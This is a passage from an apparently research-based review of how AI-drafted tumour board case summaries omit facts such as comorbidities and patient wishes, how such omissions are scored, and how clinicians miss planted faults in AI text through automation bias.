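Patients' other illnesses and their wishes are thus among the topics that meetings discuss least, and they are also the leading reasons for abandoning a recommendation. The evidence for a link is partly circumstantial, because the ratings and the follow-up studies mostly come from different teams. Still, it makes leaving out either topic more worrying than their small share of a typical summary would suggest.

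### Whether a group brings out what one member knows

Even if someone at the meeting knows the missing fact, it still has to come up in the discussion. Psychologists have studied this problem since Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested groups with what is now called a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts favour one choice overall, but each member sees only a selection that favours another.

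Suppose the summary of Mrs Harlow's case gives everyone two reasons to prefer radiotherapy, and three members each know one reason to prefer surgery that the summary leaves out.

| Member | Reasons for radiotherapy | Reasons for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Affected lymph nodes; age 71 | Removing one lobe should be enough |
| Lung physician | Affected lymph nodes; age 71 | Her lung function is good |
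| Nurse | Affected lymph nodes; age 71 | She does not want daily hospital visits |
| All three together | Two reasons | Three reasons |

If every reason has the same weight, each member arrives favouring radiotherapy by two to one, although together they know more reasons for surgery. (Real doctors would of course weigh the reasons rather than count them.)

Stasser and Titus asked groups to choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. When every member had all the information, the groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. In other groups, each member read a partial description biased against that candidate. Discussion could have corrected this bias, but often did not. Members focused on facts that they all already had and on facts that supported their existing preferences.

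Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, and *k* people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each member who knows a fact has an independent 40% chance of mentioning it (an invented figure), a fact that all three members of a meeting know has a 78% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one of them knows has a 40% chance. If ten people attend and all of them know the first fact, its chance rises to 99%. The second fact's chance stays at 40% unless one of the newcomers also knows it. A fact that nobody in the room knows has no chance of coming up.

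The formula gives everyone the same chance of speaking. The observations of nurses suggest that it therefore overestimates the chance that the meeting will hear facts only the nurse knows, such as Mrs Harlow's wish.

#### Experiments with doctors

The same thing happens when the group members are doctors. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The researchers gave some of the information to all three physicians and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to discuss information that everyone had, and they discussed it earlier. A follow-up by Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), also titled *Diagnosing groups*, found the same pattern. The order matters in a short meeting because a two-minute discussion may end before anyone mentions a fact known to only one person.

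Repeating facts that everyone already knows may contribute very little to a decision. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on information they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

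Tumour boards have an advantage over many laboratory groups because their members usually know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues to a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but when the crucial clues were divided among members, groups whose members knew each other were more likely to identify the right suspect. A board that has met every week for years may therefore be better at drawing out a colleague's knowledge than the hidden-profile experiments suggest.

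Specialists also bring different skills to the same evidence, which helps them catch errors. *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies*, a review, found that meetings changed the diagnosis for 18% to 27% of patients and the treatment plan for 23% to 42%. In one study that Schweiger and colleagues describe, diagnoses changed mainly because radiologists looked at the scans again. So there is good support for expecting more specialists to find more errors in scans, which the board can examine again, but not in information about other illnesses or a patient's wishes.

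#### Two people watching the same aid

In experiments, adding a second person has not prevented automation bias. In Skitka's second flight experiment, pairs of students missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as students working alone. Mosier and colleagues later found that professional aircrews also made these errors with a second crew member present. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

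A tumour board has a pathologist, a surgeon and several others whose knowledge overlaps only partly. But when they all rely on a single account of the patient's other illnesses, their position is closer to that of a two-person crew in a flight simulator, who can both see the same gauges and may each leave the checking to the other.

The hidden-profile work also suggests that omissions by a clinician differ from omissions by a language model. An oncologist who writes the summary may read the kidney letter and leave it out to save space, but still knows about it and can mention it if somebody proposes cisplatin. In the formula, *k* is then at least one. If software leaves the letter out and the reviewer never opens it, *k* may be zero. The meeting could therefore be less likely to recover the missing fact when software wrote the summary, even if the two summaries have identical gaps. This is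 an inference from how groups share information, and it fails if the reviewer already knows the patient well or the clinician also never found the letter.

### A simulation with four colorectal cancer teams

*User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) reports on AID-SIM-2, a simulation in which real teams received the same cases in different formats. Four teams in Denmark and Norway each held four simulated meetings in their usual rooms, discussing the cases of six past patients at each.

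The first meeting used an ordinary free-text description. The second added a risk group from AID-SURG, a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of dying within a year of surgery. The third replaced the ordinary presentation with MDT+, a structured display that always puts a given item, such as a laboratory result, in the same place. The fourth combined MDT+ with the risk group. Every team discussed all 24 patients, and the researchers rotated the cases so that each patient appeared once in every format, producing 96 decisions.

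The format seems to have made little difference to the recommended treatments. All four teams agreed on many of them, and some of the disagreements reflected local habits. For example, each team saw the cases of two middle-risk patients in different formats, but two teams recommended immunotherapy for both patients and the other two recommended removing part of the bowel for both.

The teams also did not simply adopt the model's risk groups. In the paper's case-by-case results, a team's risk group differed from the model's in 12 of the 48 decisions made with the model's answer available, and in seven of the 48 made without it. These numbers are too small to show that the model encouraged disagreement, but they give no sign that teams automatically deferred to it. The clinicians were less sure that this would last, and one worried that people who work with a system every day may become less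 likely to question it.

The evidence on how the discussions changed is weaker because it comes from questionnaires and interviews rather than ratings of what people said. The 24 clinicians who answered the questionnaire were generally positive, and two-thirds preferred MDT+ and the risk group together. All 12 interviewees saw standardisation as the main benefit, and the researchers concluded from the interviews that the detailed patient overview was less essential than the risk model. But 10 of the 12 were surgeons, and the researchers acknowledge that enthusiasts were more likely to take part.

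In one case, a woman with a tumour at the start of the large bowel had severe anaemia, several other illnesses and a high predicted risk, and many in the team doubted whether to operate. Then a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the others changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the blood loss that was making her so frail. The surgeon had recognised why a fact the team already knew mattered, which is different from noticing that information is missing.

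The simulation did not test AI-written summaries. The researchers also did not plant omissions in the cases, so the study cannot show whether a structured display would help a team spot one. A fixed place for each laboratory result might well have revealed that Mrs Harlow's kidney value was missing, but her wish might have been easier to overlook. Several participants hoped the display would make discussions less emotional, and one called emotions "just noise" during the conference. A colleague who mentioned that Mrs Harlow's husband has dementia could easily seem to be adding noise, although his dementia is a practical reason for choosing one treatment over another.

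The teams did have a sensible way to handle not knowing a patient's wishes. For one high-risk patient, three of the four recommended discussing the risks and the patient's wishes thoroughly, and operating only if the patient then wanted surgery. Mrs Harlow's board could likewise make its recommendation depend on a new kidney test and a conversation about daily treatment. It could do this without having seen the nurse's note or the old letter, but somebody would have to realise that both questions were still open.

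## What AI-drafted tumour board summaries leave out

Researchers measure what an AI draft leaves out in different ways. Some compare the draft with a clinician's summary of the same patient. Others choose a fixed set of questions and check the draft against the answers in the patient's record. Others use no reference list and ask oncologists how complete the draft seems. These methods can give very different results on similar drafts, so a completeness figure means little unless readers know which method produced it.

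### Where a fact can drop out

Mrs Harlow's wish to avoid daily hospital visits could be missing from a draft because the nurse never wrote down the telephone call, the software never received the nurse's note, or the model processed the note but left her wish out. The board lacks the same information in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy, and most tests count only some of these omissions.

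| What happened | What could restore the fact | Do tests of AI drafts count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Somebody who has spoken to the patient | Rarely, because the record gives no sign of it |
| The record contains it, but the notes given to the model do not | A reviewer who opens the full record, or a rule that supplies more notes | Sometimes; some researchers remove such facts before scoring |
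| The notes given to the model contain it, but the summary does not | A reviewer, a better prompt or a better model | Yes, if it is on the researchers' list |

AI drafts are at a disadvantage when a fact was never recorded, because a clinician can still add something the patient said in clinic that morning, though the missing fact is not strictly an omission by the AI.

### How TBFact scores a draft

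Blondeel and colleagues developed a scoring method called TBFact to test Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO). A language model does the scoring in four steps.

It first splits both the clinician's reference summary and the AI draft into short, separately checkable claims, such as "the brain MRI was clear". It then grades each claim's importance to a tumour board as high, medium or low. A change of stage or a genetic result that points to a particular drug would rank high.

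In the third step, the model checks whether the other text supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. Checking the reference's claims against the draft gives recall, and checking the draft's claims against the reference gives precision. Finally, the model labels reference claims missing from the draft as omissions, and draft claims missing from the reference as unsupported. The "unsupported" label can mislead, because a claim that the clinician left out of the reference may still be true and in the record.

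Suppose a clinician's summary of Mrs Harlow's case makes ten claims, and TBFact looks for them in an AI draft. (The example is invented.)

| Claims in the reference summary | Result for the draft |
|---|---|
| She is 71; she has squamous cell lung cancer; it is in the right upper lobe; it is stage IIIA; it has reached the central lymph nodes; it has not spread further; she has had no treatment | All seven fully present |
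| Her eGFR was 41 in January 2025 | Partly present: the draft mentions chronic kidney disease but gives no value |
| Biopsies confirmed the cancer on 12 February | Partly present: the draft gives no date |
| She does not want daily hospital visits | Absent |

If *F* claims are fully present and *P* partly present out of *N*, and each partial match earns a credit of *w*, then

recall = (*F* + *wP*) / *N*.

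The draft scores 0.70 (7/10) with no credit for partial matches, 0.80 with half credit, and 0.90 with full credit. The two partial matches count equally in each score, although the missing biopsy date hardly matters and the missing eGFR could determine whether she gets cisplatin.

Grading by importance can hide an omission completely. If the model graded her wish low and the other nine claims high, recall on high-importance claims would be 8/9 at half credit, or 0.89. The draft would score better because the omitted wish no longer counted.

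### Microsoft's test on 71 patients

Blondeel and colleagues applied TBFact to summaries for 71 patients whose cases had gone to molecular tumour boards, which look for treatments matched to a tumour's genetics. The reference summaries came from meeting transcripts, where clinicians had given short summaries in varying formats. A language model reorganised these into a standard layout. HAO's patient history agent, running on GPT-4.1, wrote the drafts, once with a generic prompt and once with a specialised one. The specialised prompt specified date order and prioritised biomarkers, lines of treatment with the patient's response, and the state of the disease on scans.

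| Prompt | Recall, all facts | Recall, high-importance facts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Specialised | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Better instructions roughly halved the loss on high-importance facts. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gain comes from matching the reference more closely, because the prompt asked for the same kinds of facts that clinicians had favoured in their summaries. Their description of the prompt mentions neither other illnesses nor patients' wishes.

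The researchers also report that the drafts captured 94% of high-importance information when partial matches count. They call the 0.84 "strict", which a footnote defines as counting only full matches, but the footnote also gives partial matches half credit. The 0.84 probably includes half credit, because the description of the method also uses it. In that case, 74% of the facts were fully present and 20% partly present, rather than 84% and 10%.

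Either way, the drafts completely omitted about 6% of high-importance facts. The references contained 816 such facts, so roughly 49 were missing, or two for every three patients. On the half-credit reading, each patient's draft also had more than two important facts with some detail missing.

#### Facts removed before scoring

These figures leave out about a quarter of what the clinicians said. Before scoring, the researchers checked each reference fact against the patient's notes and kept only the 75.1% that the notes supported at least partly. One fact they removed was that a patient had felt fatigued during a cycle of chemotherapy. Somebody mentioned this at the meeting, but it was not in the exported record.

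The filter makes the test fair to the model, which cannot summarise a note it never received. Some notes were missing because the researchers had removed identifying details from the data, and a hospital using the software would still have those notes. But a board needs to hear the relevant facts whether or not the model received them. If the drafts contained none of the removed facts, their recall against everything in the clinicians' summaries would be about 0.53 instead of 0.71. The right figure for a working hospital probably lies between the two, depending on how often clinicians speak from memory.

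#### Longer drafts

The drafts were also much longer than the references, averaging 61 facts per patient against 22. Precision was therefore low, at 0.45 overall, but the extra facts were mostly true. The researchers found support in the notes for 96.3% of the drafts' facts, and most of the rest were reasonable inferences from several notes, such as that a patient had had multiple operations. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, from the Mayo Clinic, also found higher recall than precision. High recall is easier to reach with nearly three times as many facts, and the presenter may have to cut most of them before the meeting.

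#### The reference summary as answer key

Blondeel and colleagues conclude that the drafts matched the information quality of current summaries. Their test can't establish this because it scored the drafts against the clinicians' summaries. By that measure, a clinician's summary would get a perfect 1.0 no matter how much it left out.

Suppose a record contains 12 decisive facts. The clinician includes ten of them and the AI draft includes ten, but only eight are the same. The two summaries are equally complete, yet the draft's recall is 0.80, and the two facts that only the draft includes lower its precision. If both texts leave out Mrs Harlow's kidney disease, however, TBFact records no omission. The results therefore can't be used to estimate *a* and *h* in the break-even formula, which requires a list of decisive facts drawn up from the whole record.

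The automated scoring is also imperfect. Medically trained annotators agreed with each other on 97.6% of judgements about whether a text supported a claim, but TBFact agreed with them on only 88%. Its 12% error rate is twice the share of high-importance facts reported as wholly absent. Mistakes in opposite directions will partly cancel out in an average over 71 patients, so the difference between the two prompts is probably real, but the score is much less reliable for a single patient.

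### What oncologists' ratings measure

Oncologists can rate drafts without an answer key. Yim and colleagues collected about 13,000 expert judgements on drafts from several families of models. Four of their five datasets included ratings of case summaries, and the fifth covered only treatment recommendations. They report average ratings of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 across institutions, but the best model's supporting data scored 3.38 in the molecular tumour board dataset, and one model's patient descriptions at Essen averaged 2.93.

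The oncologists did notice gaps. In the molecular dataset, they rated Gemini's descriptions 4.32 for factual accuracy but 3.17 for completeness. For two datasets, experts also checked the descriptions fact by fact, giving half credit when a draft mentioned a fact but got a detail wrong or left one out. These counts can be compared with the overall ratings.

| Dataset | Reference facts found in the drafts | Average overall rating |
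|---|---|---|
| Molecular tumour boards (four models) | 44% to 46% | 3.26 to 3.57 |
| Stanford chest cancer board (two models) | 92% to 96% | 3.96 to 4.08 |

The share of reference facts included in the drafts was twice as high in one dataset as in the other, but the ratings differed by only about half a point. The comparison isn't clean, because different oncologists rated different kinds of summary and Stanford's 999-character limit leaves much less room for a draft and a reference to diverge. Still, a hospital that saw only the 3.57 rating would be unlikely to guess that more than half of the reference facts were missing.

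In the molecular dataset, the oncologists' completeness ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the share of the draft's facts that were correct (0.45) than with the share of reference facts it contained (0.40). This suggests that raters judge completeness partly by the quality of what the draft includes. At Stanford, where the texts were short enough to compare easily, completeness ratings correlated more strongly with the share of reference facts included (0.67 against 0.50).

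#### High marks for different texts

Yim and colleagues also found that oncologists often gave high ratings to drafts that differed substantially from their own summaries. In one published example, an oncologist's summary of a 64-year-old man with lung cancer listed coronary artery disease, diabetes and a stroke. Of these, Gemini's draft mentioned only the diabetes. The oncologist also described a biopsy of the right upper lobe, whereas the draft put the cancer on the left. The oncologist rated the draft 4 for completeness and 5 for factual accuracy.

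The draft also mentioned an important problem that the oncologist had left out. The man had severe obstructive lung disease, with lung function at 40% on a standard breathing test, and the draft included the question of whether he was fit for chemotherapy with radiotherapy. A generous rating was perhaps reasonable, because each text contained information that the other lacked. But a board that received only the draft would not have heard about his stroke.

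In the second example, a draft on a 78-year-old man left out his mild coronary artery disease and raised cholesterol, and the oncologist gave it the top rating of 5 on every measure. The oncologist may have decided that neither condition mattered to the question of treatment after surgery, or may not have noticed they were missing. Clinicians' ratings are a poor check on completeness because they don't distinguish between these two cases.

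These raters were also better placed than many reviewers would be, because oncologists in this dataset wrote their own summaries from the patient's notes. They had therefore recently read about the heart disease whose omission they accepted. In a more demanding check, a clinician would first list the decisive facts from the record, then look for each one in the draft.

#### Automated judges

Researchers would like software to rate case summaries because experts' time is expensive. In Yim and colleagues' study, an AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with oncologists' ratings, with most correlations between 0.2 and 0.3. For draft descriptions from a regional American cancer centre, the correlation was close to zero. The 13 oncologists who rated them had given 91% a 4 or a 5 overall, so there was little variation for the software to predict.

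A revised version of TBFact did somewhat better on descriptions in some datasets, with a best result of 0.34. In the molecular dataset, its recall score correlated well (0.71) with experts' fact-by-fact counts, so it could count facts reasonably well there. But the count was a poor guide to how much the oncologists liked the draft. At Stanford, its agreement with the expert counts fell to 0.25.

Other studies give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, cites one study that found high agreement between an AI judge and human evaluators of clinical summaries, and a comparison in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), an AI judge gave some of 103 summaries low marks for completeness. The researchers read those summaries and found that the main reason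 was a trivial one, that the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence.

Automated judges seem to do better on narrow questions. Ellis-Caleo and colleagues validated a judge that checks individual facts in Stanford's summaries. According to Kiiskinen and colleagues, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

A hospital using AI drafts every week won't have a clinician's summary to compare each one with. Yim and colleagues therefore tried a version of TBFact that checks the draft against the whole record. It tests only whether the draft's statements have support, so a draft of one true sentence would get a perfect score. Its correlation with oncologists' ratings at Essen was 0.14, half that of the version that uses a clinician's summary, and they advise against using it alone.

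### VISTA Architect and the fixed list

Kiiskinen and colleagues checked VISTA Architect's answers on 15 items that matter to a chest tumour board against the patient record, so that they didn't have to rely on clinicians' summaries. The items were date of birth, sex, smoking, diagnosis, tissue type, distant spread, lymph nodes, genetic tests, general fitness, side effects and other illnesses, previous surgery, current drugs, radiotherapy, date of the last CT scan, and allergies. Across 1,180 patients, the system got 96.4% of the 17,700 answers right. It made 637 errors, or about one for every two patients. It was never wrong on date of birth or sex, and its accuracy on the other 13 items was slightly under 96%.

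The system keeps the entries from the patient's original record in a lower layer and the merged timeline in an upper one. For one patient, about 1,750 items in the lower layer became 77 in the upper one. Every event on the timeline links to at least one original entry.

Building the timeline in advance seems to prevent many losses of information. The researchers compared VISTA Architect with a simpler system that searched the record for relevant passages for each question. On 30 patients, the simpler system got about 67% of answers right and VISTA Architect 97%. On questions about previous surgery, the figures were 37% and 97%. An old operation may appear only once, in a note from years ago, and a keyword search can easily miss it.

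#### Facts that are not on the list

A score for accuracy on 15 items does not measure whether a summary includes anything else. Leaving out Mrs Harlow's kidney disease could lower the system's score, because it belongs under "other illnesses". Her wish to avoid daily hospital visits does not belong under any of the headings, so a summary could omit it and still get a perfect score.

Even when an omitted item is on the list, leaving it out may lower the score very little. Kiiskinen and colleagues' invented case with the missed CT scan and underactive thyroid still averages 9.33 out of 10. The evaluation also scored the system's structured fields, not the four-line note for the board, so it would not catch a fact that is correct in the database but left out when the model writes the note.

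According to its published instructions, the AI judge, GPT-5, was given basic details, the dates of operations and only the last 120,000 characters of each patient's record. If an older illness appeared nowhere in that material, the judge could not detect that the system had missed it. For previous surgery, the researchers say they deliberately included old operations unrelated to the cancer, but the instructions restricted the judge to operations for the current cancer. The 95.2% accuracy on that item is therefore weak evidence that the system finds a patient's earlier operations.

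A clinician checked 480 of the judge's decisions against the charts of 30 patients, agreed with 95.4% of them and was uncertain about the rest. The judge had also caught all six of the system's errors in that sample. The check supports the accuracy figure for the chosen items, but it can't show what a longer list would have revealed.

A form can include less obvious items, such as whether the patient has refused treatment. Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*, describe software that fills in a lung tumour board form with this field. In a small test by the firm that makes the software, the best of six models completed 80% of fields correctly on ten synthetic cases. The form opens further questions only after certain answers, so if the model wrongly enters "no" for refused treatment, the questions about the details never appear and that whole block of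 information is missing.

### Pathology reports, where AI summaries were more complete

A fairer comparison scores the clinician's summary and the AI draft against the same source. Liu, John, Sarkar and their colleagues at Northwestern University did this in *Toward Automating the Summarization of Cancer Pathology Reports*. They collected pathology reports and physicians' existing summaries for 94 lung cancer patients, then gave the reports to six open-source models to summarize.

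Experts rated the summaries from four of the six models as more complete than the physicians' and comparably correct. The result for one of the four, Llama 3.1, held up when several evaluators rated its summaries. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* adds that the gap was largest for molecular and genetic findings, which often determine whether a patient can have a targeted drug. This may well be because physicians tire of copying out long lists of mutations.

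The models also scored higher than the physicians on every automated measure, according to The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden*. This result deserves less weight because those measures rewarded similarity to the original reports, so a physician who rephrased a finding or sensibly left out a negative test would score lower.

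The study is good evidence that *a* can be lower than *h* for one part of a case summary. The models were small by current standards, so stronger ones should do at least as well. But the task was much easier than drafting a whole case summary, because the researchers had already picked out the right documents and nobody had to find a kidney letter among thousands of entries. The comparison of completeness also relied on ratings, which have the weaknesses described above, and published accounts of the study do not include the share of decisive facts that either group left out.

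### The facts most at risk

In the HAO test, drafts were more likely to omit less important facts. Recall with the specialised prompt was 0.84 for high-importance facts, 0.64 for medium and 0.42 for low. A summary should work this way if the importance grades are right, but a language model assigned them, and it matched human annotators only 60% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time. A fact like Mrs Harlow's wish, which is decisive for one patient and irrelevant for many others, is particularly easy to grade wrongly.

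The HAO results do not show which topics the drafts lost most often. Blondeel and colleagues leave a breakdown by type of fact to future work, so the best clues come from errors and comments in the other studies:

- **Recent scans from other hospitals.** The date of the last CT scan was VISTA Architect's weakest item, at 92.1%, mainly because of confusion between scans done at Stanford and elsewhere.
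- **Information scattered across the record.** Kiiskinen and colleagues blame fragmented notes for errors in allergies (94.8% correct) and current drugs (95.5%).
- **Other illnesses and recovery from surgery.** One oncologist in the study by Yim and colleagues praised a draft's account of the stage, biomarkers and operation, but complained that it left out the patient's other illnesses, a brain MRI result and the course after surgery.

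Genetic results are harder to classify. The pathology study suggests that models capture them better than physicians do when the models have the right report. In a separate test of VISTA Architect, a search of the finished timeline found driver mutations, the genetic changes that make a tumour grow, for only 22 of 30 patients. Some of the other eight may have had none to find, since about two-thirds of the full group had documented molecular results.

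Kiiskinen and colleagues repeated their 30-patient test with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in place of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and accuracy on the fixed list was about the same. Because accuracy was already near 97%, an improvement would be hard to detect with so few patients. Newer models might help more with free-text drafts such as HAO's, where GPT-4.1 left more room for improvement.

None of these studies reports recall separately for patients' wishes, although wishes are a leading reason for abandoning a board's recommendation. The nearest result is for resuscitation status, which VISTA Architect reported correctly for 99.5% of patients. Kiiskinen and colleagues left resuscitation status out of their main figure because software can look it up in a coded field, which it can't do for a wish like Mrs Harlow's.

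## Experiments that gave clinicians faulty AI text or advice

If an AI draft leaves out Mrs Harlow's kidney disease, the board depends on the reviewer to put it back. Tests of unreviewed drafts cannot measure *d*, the share of missing facts that reviewers restore. Some researchers have therefore given clinicians AI text or advice with deliberate faults and counted how many got through. Many did, but most of the planted faults were false statements or wrong diagnoses. Nobody seems to have measured *d* directly by planting omissions in summaries of patient records.

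### Faulty replies to patients

Many American health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and language models now draft some of the replies. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts, four of which contained a serious fault. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

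Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faults in the table below and reports that five physicians flagged the last one. For the other three, the table gives a range that covers all four drafts, taken from epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

| Fault in the draft | Kind of fault | Physicians who did not adequately fix it, out of 20 |
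|---|---|---|
| Wrongly spelled drug name | False statement | 13 to 15 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | 13 to 15 |
| No warning that the symptoms could mean a blood clot | Omission | 13 to 15 |
| No warning that a child might have diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | Omission | 15 |

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the fault in. A hospital that monitors how often its doctors edit AI drafts would not detect these missed faults.

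PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of its 20 physicians found the AI-drafted replies trustworthy and 75% found them safe to use, yet on average each physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four faulty drafts, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a reply with a serious fault.

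#### Omissions and false statements

The physicians were about equally bad at catching missing facts and false ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that check clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they take the physicians' results as a sign that omissions are especially hard for AI checkers but not for human reviewers.

Two drafts of each kind are very little evidence, though, and these omissions came with a strong clue. The child's symptoms were in the message the physician was answering, and the draft attributed them to a stomach virus, which gave the physician a statement to disagree with. Even so, 15 of 20 physicians missed this kind of omission, which is worrying. A draft that left out Mrs Harlow's eGFR would give no such clue, so the omission would be harder to notice.

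#### How far the simulation resembles practice

Planted faults appeared in 22% of the drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound, which is one reason *d* might fall as drafts improve.

Nobody in the simulation wrote replies without AI. Some of the 15 physicians might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without the draft, so the draft may not have caused all 15 misses.

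Clinicians at work can also ignore a draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several from live use. In three of the live pilots, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though this later rose to 36% in one of them. In that pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The simulation probably exaggerates how often an untouched draft reaches a patient.

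This evidence may be a better guide to tumour boards than to patient messages in this respect, because doctors are much more tempted to keep a poor case summary than a poor draft reply. A doctor can replace a poor reply with two sentences of their own in less than a minute, but replacing a poor summary means preparing the case by hand.

### What oncologists kept from the draft

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested whether doctors who edit an AI reply end up saying what they would have said anyway. Six radiation oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients as they would in practice, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. The researchers did not plant any faults in the drafts. Each oncologist handled 26 messages at both stages.

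The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also similar in content to the drafts, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.81), while both differed clearly from the oncologists' own. Compared with the oncologists' replies, GPT-4's drafts contained more education and advice on self-care, but were less likely to include instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps.

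This kind of loss matters for a case summary. An oncologist writing unaided might tell a patient to come to the hospital today, but omit that advice when editing a draft that doesn't mention it. The study is also one of the few to compare edited AI text with the same doctors' unaided writing. The comparison is limited because the unaided stage always came first and only six doctors took part. A difference in content also doesn't by itself make the edited replies worse. A 34-word unaided reply leaves out a lot, and Chen and colleagues note that the drafts made replies more informative.

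The oncologists also judged the drafts' safety. In 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologist thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one, death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of drafts were safe and usable without edits.

#### Agreement between doctors

The drafts made the oncologists' replies more similar in content. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between two doctors on the content of a reply using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.10 when the doctors wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited drafts.

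This consistency weakens the case for asking a second person to review a draft, though a hospital might welcome it. Two oncologists who started from the same draft of Mrs Harlow's summary might well leave out the same things. If they summarised her record separately, they would probably leave out different things, and comparing their summaries would expose some of the gaps.

#### Later evidence on editing

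Drafts have improved since then. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these drafts would need much less editing.

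Less editing could mean there is less to correct or that people are checking less, and Cao and colleagues did not set out to separate these explanations. At NYU Langone, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries, but supervising physicians flagged more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

Time savings are also uncertain. The oncologists in the 2024 study felt that a draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases. But in one live trial that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

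The best evidence against the view that AI text strongly influences clinicians comes from a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The researchers compared clinical notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with notes from a group without it. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plan. They take this as evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the AI's assessment.

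Those physicians saw the patients themselves, so they had a second source of information whether or not they read the AI text carefully. Mrs Harlow's own oncologist is in a similar position, but the surgeon who first sees her case on a slide lacks that second source.

### Wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment

Other experiments test for commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice. They resemble the use of case summaries less closely than the message studies do, but they are better controlled.

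#### Mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2023, before language models were common in hospitals. As Sánchez describes the design, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

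| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy is startling because the evidence was on the screen the whole time. Experience reduced the drop considerably, which matters for hospitals that plan to have assistants prepare summaries, since a junior reviewer may be much less willing to overrule a draft. But an experienced radiologist can see that a mammogram doesn't fit the AI's suggestion, whereas an oncologist reading a summary can't tell from experience that it leaves out a letter about the patient's kidneys.

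The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it cannot show how the radiologists would have done unaided. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older research on computer-aided detection in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without the software. It also cites evidence that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complicated. If that applies to text, long patient records should make the bias worse.

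#### A trial with physicians trained to use AI

Hospitals often propose training as a remedy for automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had already completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

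The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). The second outcome in the table is the score for the physician's first-choice diagnosis, with half marks for a reasonable alternative (MedPath).

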